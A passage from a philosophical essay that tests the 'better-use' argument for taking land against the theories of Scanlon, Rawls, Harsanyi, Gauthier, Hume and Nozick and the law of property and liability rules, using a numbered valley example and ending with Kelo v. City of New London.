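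Scanlon's main reply to Parfit is that under a principle requiring everyone to give up an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it, nobody could count on keeping their own organs. Parfit considered only what Grey and White would gain or lose from one transplant. Landholders under the permission likewise could not count on keeping their land, even if no newcomer ever approached them. Bentham made a similar point about security, but he treated people's fear as a harm to add to the total, whereas Scanlon treats it as a reason for each person to reject the principle.

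White also has less to gain from the principle than Parfit supposed, since he could keep the new organ only until someone who would benefit more from it came along. Similarly, the newcomers could hold the valley only until a third group arrived that would use it better. This weakens their reason for wanting the permission, unless they can expect to be the better users wherever they go. Scanlon's reply works best when the same people might gain from a principle at some times and lose at others, but very productive newcomers might hardly ever lose.

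Some people might gladly give up security in return for the right to claim better land. Scanlon would allow that a person can reasonably choose this for himself. But someone who rejects the ban also makes that choice for other people, who may just as reasonably prefer to keep what they have. Farmers could agree among themselves to hand over fields to whoever would use them best, but their agreement would not commit their neighbours to do the same.

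The ban need not be absolute. Scanlon thinks a person may break a promise when keeping it would leave a third party in serious need. But promises would be worthless if people could break them whenever somebody else would benefit more. For land, this suggests an exception for people without water in a drought, or for an epidemic, but not for every larger gain. Instead of choosing a ratio of gain to loss, we can also ask how secure landholders would be if people knew about the exception. An exception for gains more than six times the loss could leave landholders fairly secure where newcomers who would gain that much are rare, but very insecure where they are common.

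The legal philosopher Liam Murphy thinks this line of argument treats morality too much like lawmaking. Lawmakers can consider what would happen if people followed a rule, because enforcement ensures that most will. Moral philosophers have no reason to assume any particular level of acceptance, and Murphy argues that the effects a principle would have if people accepted it don't matter morally. If nobody copies the newcomers, the general insecurity that Scanlon describes will never occur.

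For land, Scanlon can answer part of this objection by pointing to existing practices. He holds that it is wrong to break a widely accepted practice if people need some practice of that kind to avoid a result they all have strong reason not to want, and the accepted one is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome. His example is privacy, where people need conventions to settle what others may look at or read. The residents' rules about land seem to serve a similar need. But the newcomers can ask whether a practice that leaves each of them 40 points worse off is fair to them. To answer that, we would have to compare the two sides' objections again.

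### Agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Unlike Scanlon's parties, the parties in John Rawls's theory do not know who they are. Rawls (1971), in *Justice as Fairness*, describes principles that free and rational people would accept to further their own interests from an initial position of equality. A *veil of ignorance* hides facts about themselves that could bias their choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they still know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics. Since any of them could turn out to be a resident, they all consider what happens to the residents out of self-interest.

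The result depends on how the parties choose. John Harsanyi, who also defended rule utilitarianism, supposed that each person has an equal chance of being anybody and should choose whatever gives the highest expected well-being, which is the same as the highest average well-being. Rawls thought that people making such an important choice would pay special attention to the worst position they might end up in.

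| Outcome | Average well-being | Worst-off position |
|---|---|---|
| No taking | 10 | 10 |
| A: no compensation | 27 | 4 |
| B: residents restored | 27 | 10 |
| C: residents better off than before | 27 | 20 |
| Dispersed version, no compensation | 10.8 | 4 |

Harsanyi's rule permits version A. It also permits the dispersed taking, where a person behind the veil has only a 1 in 41 chance of being a resident. An actual resident can object that she will certainly lose 6 points, but someone behind the veil faces only a small chance of that loss and a large chance of gaining 1 point.

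A cautious person might still refuse the gamble in version A because she minds falling to 4 more than she would enjoy rising to 50. Harsanyi's move from her choice to the average assumes that the numbers already reflect her attitude to risk, and scholars dispute this step. In a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, the economist John Roemer denies that Harsanyi's impartial observer is a utilitarian.

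Someone who looks only at the worst-off position rejects version A, because it lowers that position from 10 to 4. But she prefers version C to leaving the residents alone, because everyone then has at least 20. She would like an equal division of the gains even better, with everyone at 27. The residents' refusal of such an offer in version D makes no difference to her, so she would let the newcomers take the valley and pay afterwards. A concern for the worst off can therefore justify dispossession as long as the residents share in the proceeds.

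Rawls's own theory is more complicated. He measured people's positions by things like income and opportunity instead of well-being, and he gave priority to basic liberties. As *A Theory of Justice and its critics* explains, people may not sacrifice these liberties even for the economic distribution that would be best for the worst off. If taking the valley violates a basic liberty, raising the residents to 20 can't justify it.

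It isn't obvious that Rawls's priority of the basic liberties protects the residents' land. Rawls counted freedom of conscience and the right to hold personal property among these liberties, but not the ownership of means of production. The residents could perhaps appeal to this priority to protect their houses and places of worship. They would find it harder to protect their fields and hunting grounds, which are most of what the newcomers want.

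Rawls's theory also has a limited scope. Its principles apply to the *basic structure* of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and the two groups may not belong to one society. If they do, its laws might reassign land to benefit the worst off, but the newcomers would have no authority to do this themselves. If they are separate peoples, a different part of his theory applies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes as a liberal foreign policy. It requires peoples to respect one another's independence and to help those too burdened to maintain decent institutions, but it does not extend his rule about the worst off to the whole world. The newcomers are not burdened in this way, so they would have to respect the residents' refusal, however productively they would use the land.

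### Judging in advance or by results

Contractualists who reject the veil still have to decide when to compare people's objections. Suppose a driver kills Bob in an accident that is nobody's fault. Looking back, Bob had a stronger objection to a principle that permits driving than anyone has to a ban, since death is worse than inconvenience. But before the accident, Bob could expect driving to make his life better, with only a tiny chance of dying from it. Philosophers call judgments based on results *ex post* and those based on people's prospects *ex ante*. In his book, Scanlon favoured judging by results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and most other contractualists now consider prospects, either alone or together with results.

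In the valley case as it stands, the two approaches agree because everyone already knows who would gain and who would lose. They can disagree about a rule that people adopt before they know this. Suppose 4,100 people know that 100 of them will one day live on land that the other 4,000 want, with the gains and losses of the dispersed version. If they all face the same odds, each has a 1 in 41 chance of losing 6 points and a 40 in 41 chance of gaining 1, an expected gain of about 0.8. The permission therefore benefits everyone when judged in advance, but when it is judged by results, 100 people will lose 6 points each so that the others can gain 1 each.

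The advance judgment brings Harsanyi's average back into contractualism when everyone faces the same odds, but it uses people's real prospects, which are rarely the same in practice. In an example adapted from Kumar, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path and dies when debris falls from a plane. Jeb had an objection in advance, because he faced the risk without the benefits of flying. One reply is that he does benefit from a broader principle that lets all people live as they choose, even when this puts others at slight risk. That reply doesn't work against residents who will never be newcomers on anyone else's land, because the permission to take land would end the way of life they have chosen.

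Judging in advance can also favour the residents. Suppose the valley would give 100 of the 4,000 newcomers 40 points each and the rest nothing, and nobody knows which 100. Each newcomer's expected gain is 1 point, as in the dispersed version, so a resident's certain loss of 6 is the stronger objection. Once the 100 are identified, each can object to missing out on 40 points, which is a stronger objection than a resident's. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that judging in advance makes knowing who would gain matter when it shouldn't. He suggests comparing results, but counting the risks people live under as burdens along with the harms that occur. This would help the residents, who could object to years of worrying about eviction as well as to the eviction itself.

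*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount an objection by the objective risk, not by what people happen to know. If one valley's soil already makes it the only place the newcomers will want, the people there face almost certain eviction, even if they think the odds are 1 in 41. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should consider only results, because judging in advance has implications they would find very hard to accept. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that advance judgments can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If the permission was a good bet for the people who lost their valley, it isn't clear what they could still ask for.

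### Whether "reasonable" assumes the answer

A defender of better use might suspect that contractualists protect the residents by calling their objections reasonable and the newcomers' objections unreasonable. Thomas Nagel warned that Scanlon's method works only if it doesn't rely on the principles it is supposed to justify. If a resident may reject the permission because the valley is rightfully hers, his method adds nothing to a theory of property.

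Scanlon agrees that this would be a failure. He says it wouldn't help to argue that Grey may keep his organ because he has a right to it, since contractualism is meant to explain what having a right amounts to. He uses "reasonable" to mean what a person has sufficient reason to do, given a certain range of considerations. A person who refuses to believe good evidence, for example, can be unreasonable without doing anything immoral. The moral content comes from requiring people to consider one another's personal reasons and give similar reasons the same importance.

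We can check whether the argument is circular by describing the valley without mentioning rights. If the land is taken, each resident falls to 4 points, the residents lose their say over where they live, and landholders in general become less secure. If it isn't, each newcomer misses out on 40 points and stays at 10. None of these descriptions depends on the taking being wrong, so the argument isn't circular in any simple way.

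But people can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether the residents' reasons are sufficient. Someone who already believes the land belongs to the residents will probably give their say much more weight than someone who doesn't. In the introduction to *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), Scanlon writes that he is still struggling with how much moral content judgments of this kind already have. He also accepts that they can be less clear than the conclusions they are meant to explain. Most people are surer that Grey may keep his organ than about how to weigh secure possession of organs against the chance to claim one.

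The dispersed version leaves less room for this sort of disagreement, at least on Scanlon's original view. A resident there can object without mentioning her say over her home, because she would lose six times as much as any newcomer would gain. In version A, a resident has to persuade someone who may have no settled opinion about the valley that a say over one's home, or security, or a fall to 4, matters more than another person's 40 points.

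## Agreement between unequal parties: Gauthier's defence of settlement

Under Scanlon's test, the newcomers' strength doesn't count in their favour, but contractarians begin with what each side wants and could get on its own. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier developed this approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and applied it there to the European settlement of North America. He held that the settlers' technology could support more people in greater comfort, and concluded that the native inhabitants had no grounds to complain that the settlers came without their consent. Few philosophers of his standing have come so close to accepting the better-use principle.

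### Where the bargaining starts

Gauthier thinks of morality as a set of limits on self-interest that rational people would accept because they all gain from cooperating. A bargain over these gains needs a starting point, which is what each party has if the talks fail. Suppose the newcomers can get the valley only by agreement. If the talks fail, everyone stays at 10, and if they succeed, there are 3,400 extra points to share. Gauthier's rule for sharing them, *maximin relative benefit*, is to express each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could have gained, and to make the smallest fraction as large as possible. If we treat each group as one party, the rule splits the gain equally and everyone ends up at 27.

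Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains Gauthier's disagreement with the economist James Buchanan over where bargaining should start. Buchanan started from the "natural distribution", meaning what people would hold after seizing what they could from one another and defending the rest. Strong newcomers could then begin the talks as if they already had the valley. Gauthier thought it would be irrational for the weaker party to keep such a bargain. Once both sides have stopped fighting, neither would gain by starting again, so the threat behind the bargain is not credible. Rewarding a former predator also encourages others to attack first and negotiate afterwards.

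Gauthier therefore wanted the parties to bargain only with what they had acquired without taking advantage of one another. To define taking advantage, he extended Locke's proviso, a condition on taking land, to all dealings between people who hope to cooperate, following Nozick's interpretation of it. *Right constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) quotes a passage in which the proviso "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". People may make others worse off when this is the only way to avoid becoming worse off themselves, but they must then do as little damage as they can.

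Gauthier measured "better" and "worse" against what each person could have expected if the other had been absent. By this measure, I make you worse off if I push you into a river, but not if I find you drowning and walk on, because you would have drowned without me.

This baseline also has stranger consequences. Suppose you live upstream of me and tip your waste into the river. You harm me but gain nothing from my being there, since you could have tipped in the same waste if nobody had lived downstream. Gauthier accepted that if we have no other dealings, you need not have broken the proviso. Sauvé's *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations* (1995) adds that on this theory you could accidentally poison me to death without doing anything morally wrong.

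### The proviso in the valley

The same reasoning gives an alarming result in the valley. The residents would have 10 each without the newcomers. The newcomers would reach 50 each if there were no residents and the valley were empty, and they also reach 50 in version A. They make the residents worse off but gain nothing from dealing with them. If the newcomers stayed away, they would end up 40 points below their own baseline. Read literally, the proviso therefore allows them to take the land without compensating the residents for it. They would owe the residents only for the products of the residents' work that they used, such as cleared fields and stored grain.

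Torek makes a similar argument about a single field. If I farm a fertile plot and my neighbour has only poorer ground, she may take enough of my crop to bring herself up to what she would have had without me, and she owes me nothing. If I am an inept farmer, she might take the whole crop and still fall short. But I don't break the proviso by farming the plot either. Torek concludes that Gauthier's principles give people extensive liberties to use land and few rights to stop others from interfering. In the valley, neither the residents who stay nor the newcomers who move in would be doing anything wrong, so the stronger group would probably end up with the land.

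Gauthier wanted a more settled result, and for land ownership he changed the baseline to how everyone had lived under common use. He imagined several families using an island in common until Eve, the head of one of them, claims part of it for her family alone. Because she can count on keeping her plot, she farms it intensively and can live better on less space. She gives up her right to use the rest, so the others may also live better than before, and they can trade with her. Gauthier concluded that nobody need be worse off than under common use.

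Version A breaks the proviso if we compare it with how people lived before, because the residents fall from 10 to 4. Version B satisfies the proviso because it pays what Gauthier called *full compensation*, which leaves a person with no net loss but may be less than she could have charged in a market.

The residents therefore need to know whether Gauthier would treat the valley as theirs. He said a person who took over Eve's plot for his own use would break the proviso even more plainly than one who tried to return it to common use. If the residents hold the valley as Eve holds her plot, the newcomers are attempting what he condemned. If the valley is still common land, the newcomers can compare themselves to Eve, but she left her neighbours enough land to live better than before, while the newcomers want the whole valley.

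### The four marks and the missing consent

For North America, Gauthier also relied on a ranking of societies. González-Castán reports in *El contractualismo liberal de Gauthier como falsa ideología* that Gauthier considered one way of life superior to another if more people can live by it on the same territory, and if they live longer, have more material goods and enjoy wider opportunities. Sauvé lists the same four criteria, from page 288 of the book, as Gauthier's test for "higher stages of human development".

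Gauthier argued that European technology allowed many more people in North America to live longer and more abundant lives, with wider, though somewhat different, opportunities. If the native inhabitants had been free to choose between joining the new way of life and keeping their own, the occupation of their territory need not have been unjust. He added that they could not complain that nobody had asked them first, because the settlers could not have obtained their consent. In his view, the inhabitants could not have understood in advance a technology that widened their opportunities but replaced their old ways of life.

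Because the four marks rank whole societies, they can't show that the proviso, which protects individual people, has been met. If enough prosperous newcomers arrive, a territory can do better on all four marks while each of its original inhabitants does worse. Gauthier therefore needs the free choice to show that the inhabitants were not wronged, but his own account makes it doubtful that they had one. If the new technology replaced the old ways of life, it is hard to see how anyone could have chosen to keep them. The residents of the valley certainly couldn't, because the newcomers want all of it.

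The chance to join also has to be real. Many Cherokee took up settled farming, and the nation adopted a written constitution, but the United States still forced most of them out of the Southeast in the 1830s.

Gauthier's excuse for the missing consent is weaker still. Kant had considered the same ignorance and concluded that settlers must not exploit it. Doctors are expected to explain treatments their patients have never heard of, and settlers could likewise have bought a little land, farmed it and let their neighbours see the results. The excuse also applies only to people it would have been useless to ask. The residents in version D understand the offer and have turned it down, so Gauthier would need some other reason for overriding their refusal.

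González-Castán objects that the four marks are not shared standards. He thinks a market society and a radically different one have no common measure of what counts as a benefit. Some people see no value in a denser population, or in the chance to become mayor of a town, if they can no longer hunt as they used to. He says a consistent follower of Gauthier could only try to teach such people that they are wrong.

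This may exaggerate the difference between societies, since most people anywhere want their children to live long lives. The objection seems strongest against population density, which needn't benefit anyone who already lives on the land. We would need something like Monroe's belief that the earth should support as many people as it can to count greater density as an achievement.

Sauvé points out that the list also leaves out whether a society can sustain its standard of living. The American farmers who ploughed former Iroquois fields, for example, could have scored well on the list for a generation before their maize yields collapsed.

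The valley case assumes a measure that the residents accept, which removes the dispute about standards. Gauthier's argument then no longer needs the four marks, and the newcomers have to rely on the claim that nobody ends up worse off.

### Griffin and Flanagan

Gauthier had already made that claim in 1979 in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*, where he reviewed a collection that included Michael McDonald's essay on aboriginal rights. He argued that Canada could recognize these rights at a fairly modest cost, far below the compensation indigenous peoples were claiming. Griffin (1981) replied in *Aboriginal Rights* that Gauthier's arguments work only if radically different moral principles apply to different peoples, and that the principles applied to Europeans give Europeans better protection.

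As Griffin describes it, Gauthier's principle ensures only that people who lose their land are materially no worse off. By that standard, a stranger could take a Toronto homeowner's house without asking, as long as he left them another of the same value. Few homeowners would agree to that.

Griffin also noted that Gauthier moves from "materially no worse off" to the claim that expropriation makes people better off. In the valley, this is like promising the residents version B while describing version C. The word "materially" is another problem, because newcomers who replaced every house and meal could say they had kept to the principle, although residents who had lost their burial ground and their neighbours might still be well below 10.

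Griffin also did not think that treaties supplied the missing agreement. They covered only about a third of Canada, and their legal status was so weak that Parliament could cancel them by itself.

Eight years later, the political scientist Thomas Flanagan took up the charge of double standards in *The Agricultural Argument and Original Appropriation* (1989), which examined the argument from farming in Locke, Vattel and John Winthrop, the Puritan governor of Massachusetts. He found the argument formally consistent, because it gives Indians and Europeans the same right to take land that nobody owns. But he found that it applied to only a small portion of the land Europeans acquired, and he thought scholars should look next at sovereignty. That seems right, since a right to farm an unused meadow would not include a right to govern the people living beside it.

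A rule's formal consistency means little to the people who lose by it. A rule that anyone may take unfenced land applies to everyone, but people who already fence their land lose nothing by it. Locke didn't apply even this rule consistently, because he exempted the English commons.

In his *Reply to Professor Flanagan* (1989), Griffin argued that Indigenous peoples had already appropriated the land, as Canadian law recognized, so it was not open to a first taker. He called the European taking "second-hand original appropriation". He also warned against defining markets as efficient, because no policy follows from a tautology. Flanagan's *Reply to Professor Griffin* (1989) referred back to the closing pages of his own article.

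Even if Flanagan is right about consistency, his point does little to defend Gauthier, because it concerns unowned land, where a first taker doesn't need to be more productive than anybody else. Gauthier's principle was supposed to justify taking land from people who may have owned it. If they did own it, a defender of the principle still has to explain why it wouldn't also justify taking homes in Toronto.

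### Hume's weaker creatures

Gauthier's bargainers have something to offer one another. In the *Enquiry*, Hume considered what would happen if one side had nothing to offer and no way to cause trouble.

Hume believed that the rules of property exist because they are useful, and he tested this by imagining conditions in which they would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would divide it up, just as nobody divides up the air. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever might save them, regardless of who owned it before.

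He then imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our will: "Whatever we covet, they must instantly resign". Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, compares them to a class of slaves whose interests need not count in the conventions that create duties of justice.

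If the valley's residents were this weak, Hume would tell the newcomers to be kind to them, but he would not say that the newcomers had to leave them the land. Version D would hardly make sense, because in his view the residents would have no right to refuse.

Hume brought up colonization himself. He wrote that the great superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them, as if they were creatures too weak to resist, and to throw off justice and even humanity. The wording suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken, although he shared some of their contempt. Native Americans could resist, and often did. So Hume's argument did not excuse the colonizers, but it would apply to newcomers whom the inhabitants really could not resist.

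Hume added that men in many countries reduce women to something like slavery and are physically strong enough to keep them there, but that women can commonly break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, treats his remarks on animals, Indians and women as cases in which unequal power raises the question of where justice ends. The remark about women at least shows that a weaker group can gain protection by dividing a stronger one.

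Hume's claim that rules of property would be useless between us and the weaker creatures is true only for us, since we could take what we liked. The rules would be extremely useful to the creatures. Hume says a little later that these rules aim only at the good of mankind. If we count everybody's good, it seems arbitrary to leave out rational beings because they can't fight back. If we count only the good of those who could cause trouble, his conclusion follows, but only because we excluded the weak from the start.

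### When one side no longer needs the other

Power can shape a bargain even when it is much less unequal than in Hume's example. Suppose we return to Buchanan's starting point. The newcomers can take the valley by force, but each would lose *c* points by fighting. For simplicity, the residents lose no more by fighting than by leaving. A fight would then leave each resident at 4 and each newcomer at 50 − *c*. Both sides could do better if the newcomers compensated the residents for leaving quietly. If they shared the saving equally, each resident would end up at 4 + *c*/2 and each newcomer at 50 − *c*/2.

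| Cost of fighting to each newcomer | Each resident after the bargain | Each newcomer after the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50 |
| 4 | 6 | 48 |
| 12 | 10 | 44 |
| 30 | 19 | 35 |

Residents get back to where they began if they can make each newcomer lose 12 points. If they can't inflict any loss, they get nothing, and the newcomers have no self-interested reason to offer them even version B.

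Gauthier's proviso was meant to keep threats of this kind out of the bargain. But as Torek explains, Gauthier thought it rational to accept the proviso only insofar as people expect to benefit from cooperating with each other. It is unclear how the newcomers could expect to benefit, since they want the land and have no use for the residents' work or company. The residents can offer the land in a bargain only if the newcomers already have to respect their hold on it, but on Gauthier's theory the newcomers have to respect that hold only if they expect to gain from a bargain. If the residents can't defend the valley, the newcomers can take it without ever cooperating with them.

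Lehning quotes Gauthier as writing that morals arise from "the rational agreement of equals". Gauthier meant people who are equally rational, and such people can still differ enormously in how much they can help or harm each other.

González-Castán cites another passage, in which Gauthier says that Western Europeans and their descendants, whose thinking has been shaped by contractarian ideology, have no reason to expect to benefit from cooperating with most of the world's overpopulated or underdeveloped countries. The passage reasons that the earth's resources are finite, so those countries would gain at Westerners' expense. Gauthier may have been describing the ideology here rather than recommending it. González-Castán finds the conclusion provocative at the least, because it ignores how European countries had colonized and exploited those countries.

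People who base morality on mutual advantage can look for some less direct benefit to the newcomers. For example, the newcomers may want a rule against taking land in case a stronger third group arrives. But the rule would help them only if the third group followed it, and a group that didn't need the newcomers would have no more reason to follow it than the newcomers had. The residents might also find allies in other valleys, or among newcomers who have grown fond of them. This could protect the residents well for a long time, but only while somebody with power needed them, feared their friends or happened to like them.

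The residents may also lose bargaining power they once had. Suppose the newcomers at first need the residents as guides and buy food from them, and in return promise to leave the valley alone. A generation later, the newcomers know the country and grow their own food. The residents were wise to get the promise early, but someone must now enforce it. Griffin's point about treaties that Parliament could cancel on its own applies here.

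Gauthier could answer that if people break agreements, others will refuse to make agreements with them. This gives the newcomers a reason to keep their promise as long as they want something from other groups and those groups care how the newcomers treated the residents. The newcomers lose this reason if they become self-sufficient or can hide what they did.

A contractarian could also follow Hume and treat justice as only one part of morality. The newcomers would then owe the residents gentleness, and generous newcomers might raise them to 20, as in version C. But gentleness concerns how well the residents live, and in version D they have refused to live better on the newcomers' terms. They could ask the newcomers to leave them in the valley at 10, and kind newcomers might agree. But a contractarian would need a premise that doesn't depend on the residents' ability to help or harm the newcomers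 to show that refusing would wrong the residents.

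## Compensation, purchase and refusal

If the newcomers really would use the valley better, they can afford to buy it, even if they are strong enough to take it without paying. Any total price between 600 and 4,000 points leaves both groups better off. At a price of 2,000, each resident would end up with 24 points and each newcomer with 30. More productive newcomers have a stronger claim under the better-use principle, but they can also offer more, so they have less need to rely on that principle.

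If the residents are willing to sell, taking the valley by force makes it no more productive than buying it would. The total rises by 3,400 either way, and force only lets the newcomers keep the residents' share. A defender of better use therefore needs a case in which the newcomers can't buy.

In such a case, the newcomers might take the valley and pay for it afterwards. The theories disagree about whether this is as good as buying it. For a utilitarian, the outcomes differ only in any fear the taking causes. Gauthier's proviso requires only full compensation. On the side-constraint view, payment can't replace consent. For a contractualist, payment removes a resident's complaint about falling to 4, but not her complaint about losing her say.

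A purchase can fail even if nobody refuses. The newcomers have only 1,000 points among them before they move, so they would have to pay most of a price of 2,000 from later harvests, and the residents might not trust them to do so. But the newcomers could rent the valley instead, and the residents could reclaim it if the payments stopped. In the dispersed version, 4,000 newcomers have to raise the money together, and some may pretend not to want the land so that the others will pay for it. These problems are good reasons to improve the newcomers' financing, but they hardly justify evicting anyone.

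### Why the residents might refuse

Suppose each of the 100 residents owns one plot and the newcomers need every plot. Each owner would gain by selling for anything above 6, but each demands 50. The sale fails because the demands add up to 5,000, which is more than the valley is worth to the newcomers. These owners are *hold-outs*. Holding out can be sensible, because every owner would like to be the last to sell. If 99 of them have agreed to sell for 20 each, the newcomers would still pay up to 2,020 for the last plot, since the others are useless without it.

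Hold-outs are not evidence against the assumption that the newcomers would use the land better, because each would still lose only 6 by leaving and is bluffing about the rest. This is probably the best case for force, since a compulsory sale at 20 would leave every owner better off than the failed negotiation does. But there are often other remedies. The owners could agree to sell together and divide the price. If they already hold the valley in common, the newcomers deal with only one seller. The newcomers could also make an offer that lapses unless everyone accepts by a deadline, although this works only if the owners believe the deadline is real.

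Other residents may refuse because they value the valley above any price. Someone who turns down 40, which is as much as a newcomer would gain, may really stand to lose at least that much. If every resident would lose that much, the total loss is at least 4,000 and the newcomers' use isn't better. The valley case rules this out by stipulation, but real newcomers could only estimate the residents' losses, and a refusal is evidence that their estimate is too low.

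The conclusion is less clear if the residents put something above their own well-being. A resident who believes she owes it to her ancestors to stay might agree that leaving would lower her well-being by 6 points, and still refuse compensation worth 60. The newcomers' use is then better for everyone now living in or near the valley. Whether it is better overall depends on whether the dead have any claim, which the figures don't include.

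A resident may also refuse because she won't let other people decide for her. She might accept all of the newcomers' figures, and might even have sold for 20 if they had been willing to accept a refusal. She objects to the fact that they will take the valley whatever she says. Her refusal is the clearest test of the better-use principle because it is no evidence against the newcomers' productivity and raising the price doesn't address her objection.

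Outsiders can't easily tell these refusals apart. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, imagine a landowner called Taney who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, although several neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be holding out for more money, or he may be sentimentally attached to the land. The newcomers in the valley case are assumed to know which kind of refusal they face, but real newcomers would have to guess, and an owner who is holding out for more money has reason to claim a sentimental attachment.

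### Nozick on paying afterwards

In the fourth chapter of his book, Nozick asked why people should not be allowed to cross the boundaries set by one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation. In the valley, full compensation is 6 points for each resident, as in version B.

One of Nozick's answers concerns who gets the gains from exchange. Suppose a buyer would pay up to *n* for something and its owner would accept as little as *m*. In a voluntary sale, they could agree on any price in between. If the buyer may simply take the thing and pay full compensation, the price is always *m*, and the buyer gets the whole benefit of the exchange. In the valley, *m* is 6 and *n* is 40, so each newcomer would gain 34 and each resident nothing. Nozick thought this division unfair and arbitrary.

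We could instead require *market compensation*, meaning the price the two sides would have agreed on beforehand. But Nozick pointed out that the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate. A court could only guess whether the residents would have settled for 10 or 30, and if they would have refused every offer, no such price exists.

His other main answer is that people fear some harms even when they know they would be compensated. If you hear that someone slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000, you may think he did rather well. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. Even if he compensates his victims for their fear as well as their injuries, the people who were afraid but never got hurt receive nothing. Nozick thought this gave the public a reason to forbid such acts instead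 of merely requiring compensation for them.

Nozick didn't think every crossing causes this kind of fear. He would not spend a month in dread if he knew that someone might take his car and fully compensate him for the inconvenience. Eviction from a valley seems closer to the broken arm, since people can dread losing their home and neighbours even if they expect to live equally well elsewhere. If so, a rule requiring full compensation would calm landholders less than a utilitarian might hope. But he admitted that people raised among frequent, unpredictable acts of this kind might learn to tolerate them, in which case fear would not be a very deep reason for forbidding them.

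Nozick also explained why we shouldn't forbid every crossing that lacks prior consent. People cause accidents, and sometimes they can't find or reach the person whose consent they need, such as someone spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. If the benefits are great and the act doesn't cause general fear, it may be permissible to act first and compensate the person later. He had no precise rule for how great the benefits must be.

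This exception doesn't help the newcomers in version D. Nozick applied it where something "other than the victim's refusing to agree" prevents consent, and the residents are easy to find and have already refused. The case of hold-outs is less clear, because bargaining with 100 of them may be very expensive, and Nozick took the cost of negotiating into account. But his examples concern people who are hard to reach, whereas hold-outs have heard the offer and asked for more. Gauthier's claim that settlers could not have obtained consent would fit the exception better, if it were true.

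### Property rules and liability rules

Two years before Nozick's book appeared, Calabresi and Melamed named the two kinds of protection he was comparing. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants something must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a *liability rule*, others may take or destroy it if they pay a value set by the state. The same house can have both kinds of protection. A neighbour who wants Taney's house has to persuade him to sell, but the government can take it by compulsory purchase (called eminent domain in the United States).

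Calabresi and Melamed used hold-outs to show why a society might want liability rules. In their example, 1,000 people each own a plot in a tract called Guidacres, and each values the plot at $8,000. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn the tract into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the town and would cost the owners $8 million, but if enough owners demand more than $10,000, nobody builds it. Under a liability rule, the state sets the price, so the owners can't block the park by bluffing. If the state also taxes the citizens for the benefit, they can't avoid paying by pretending not to want the park.

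A liability rule resembles a better-use principle with a fee. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that people who value an entitlement more than its holder does can force its transfer by paying damages, which imitates the result of a market. This improves on version A because the fee discourages people who would gain little. If damages equal the residents' true loss, newcomers who expect to gain less than that will stay away, and nobody has to take their word about how productive they are.

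The result depends on who sets the damages and how accurately. If a court puts a resident's loss at 3 when it is really 6, someone who would gain 4 will take the land for 3, and the total will fall. Calabresi and Melamed accepted that compulsory purchase usually pays what land is worth "objectively", because finding out what it is worth to its owner is too hard.

### Takers who take from takers

If anyone may take land by paying damages, the residents could try paying newcomers to stay away. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1996 that this fails when damages are too low and there are many potential takers. Residents who pay one taker to stay away will face another, so they have no reason to pay the first. The land may therefore go to someone who values it less than they do.

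Bar-Gill and Persico (2016), in *Exchange Efficiency with Weak Ownership Rights*, reply that the first taker has the same problem, because somebody can take the land from him too. In their example, an owner gets 10 from an asset in each of two periods. A potential taker who would get 8 per period arrives in the first period, and another who would get 7 arrives in the second. Each can take the asset and pay damages of 3, or accept a bribe to leave it alone.

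We can work backwards from the second period, assuming that each taker accepts a payment equal to what he would gain by taking the asset. In the second period, that gain is 7 − 3 = 4, so whoever holds the asset pays 4 to keep it. The taker in the first period could therefore expect to gain 8 − 3 = 5 in that period and 8 − 4 = 4 in the next, a total of 9, compared with 13 if nobody came after him. The owner pays him 9, pays the later taker 4, and keeps the asset.

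This partly answers the worry about an endless series of takings, since the asset stays with the person who gets the most from it. But the owner has given 13 of the 20 points he got from it to people who did nothing except threaten to take it. Economists can call this efficient because efficiency depends on who ends up with the asset, not on who pays whom. In the valley, the residents wouldn't even keep the land under the efficient outcome, since the newcomers get more from it.

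The result also holds only if owners who value an asset highly are not at a systematic disadvantage, for example by receiving much lower damages than owners who value theirs less. Residents like those Locke described could easily be at such a disadvantage, since he thought their yearly benefit from an acre might not fetch a penny in England. Bar-Gill and Persico also assume a strong state that enforces damages and contracts. Without one, a newcomer could accept a bribe and come back the next year.

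### *Kelo v. City of New London*

The nearest legal case to the better-use principle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). New London, Connecticut, had lost a naval research centre that employed more than 1,500 people, and its unemployment rate was nearly double the state's. After the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research facility beside the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, the city approved a plan to redevelop 90 acres with a hotel, offices, housing and marinas. It expected the plan to create more than 1,000 jobs. The city's development agency bought most of the land from willing sellers, but nine owners of 15 properties refused to sell. Susette Kelo prized the view of the water from her house. Wilhelmina Dery had lived in hers since she was born there in 1918. The city wanted the houses because they were inside the development area, and nobody claimed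 that they were in poor condition.

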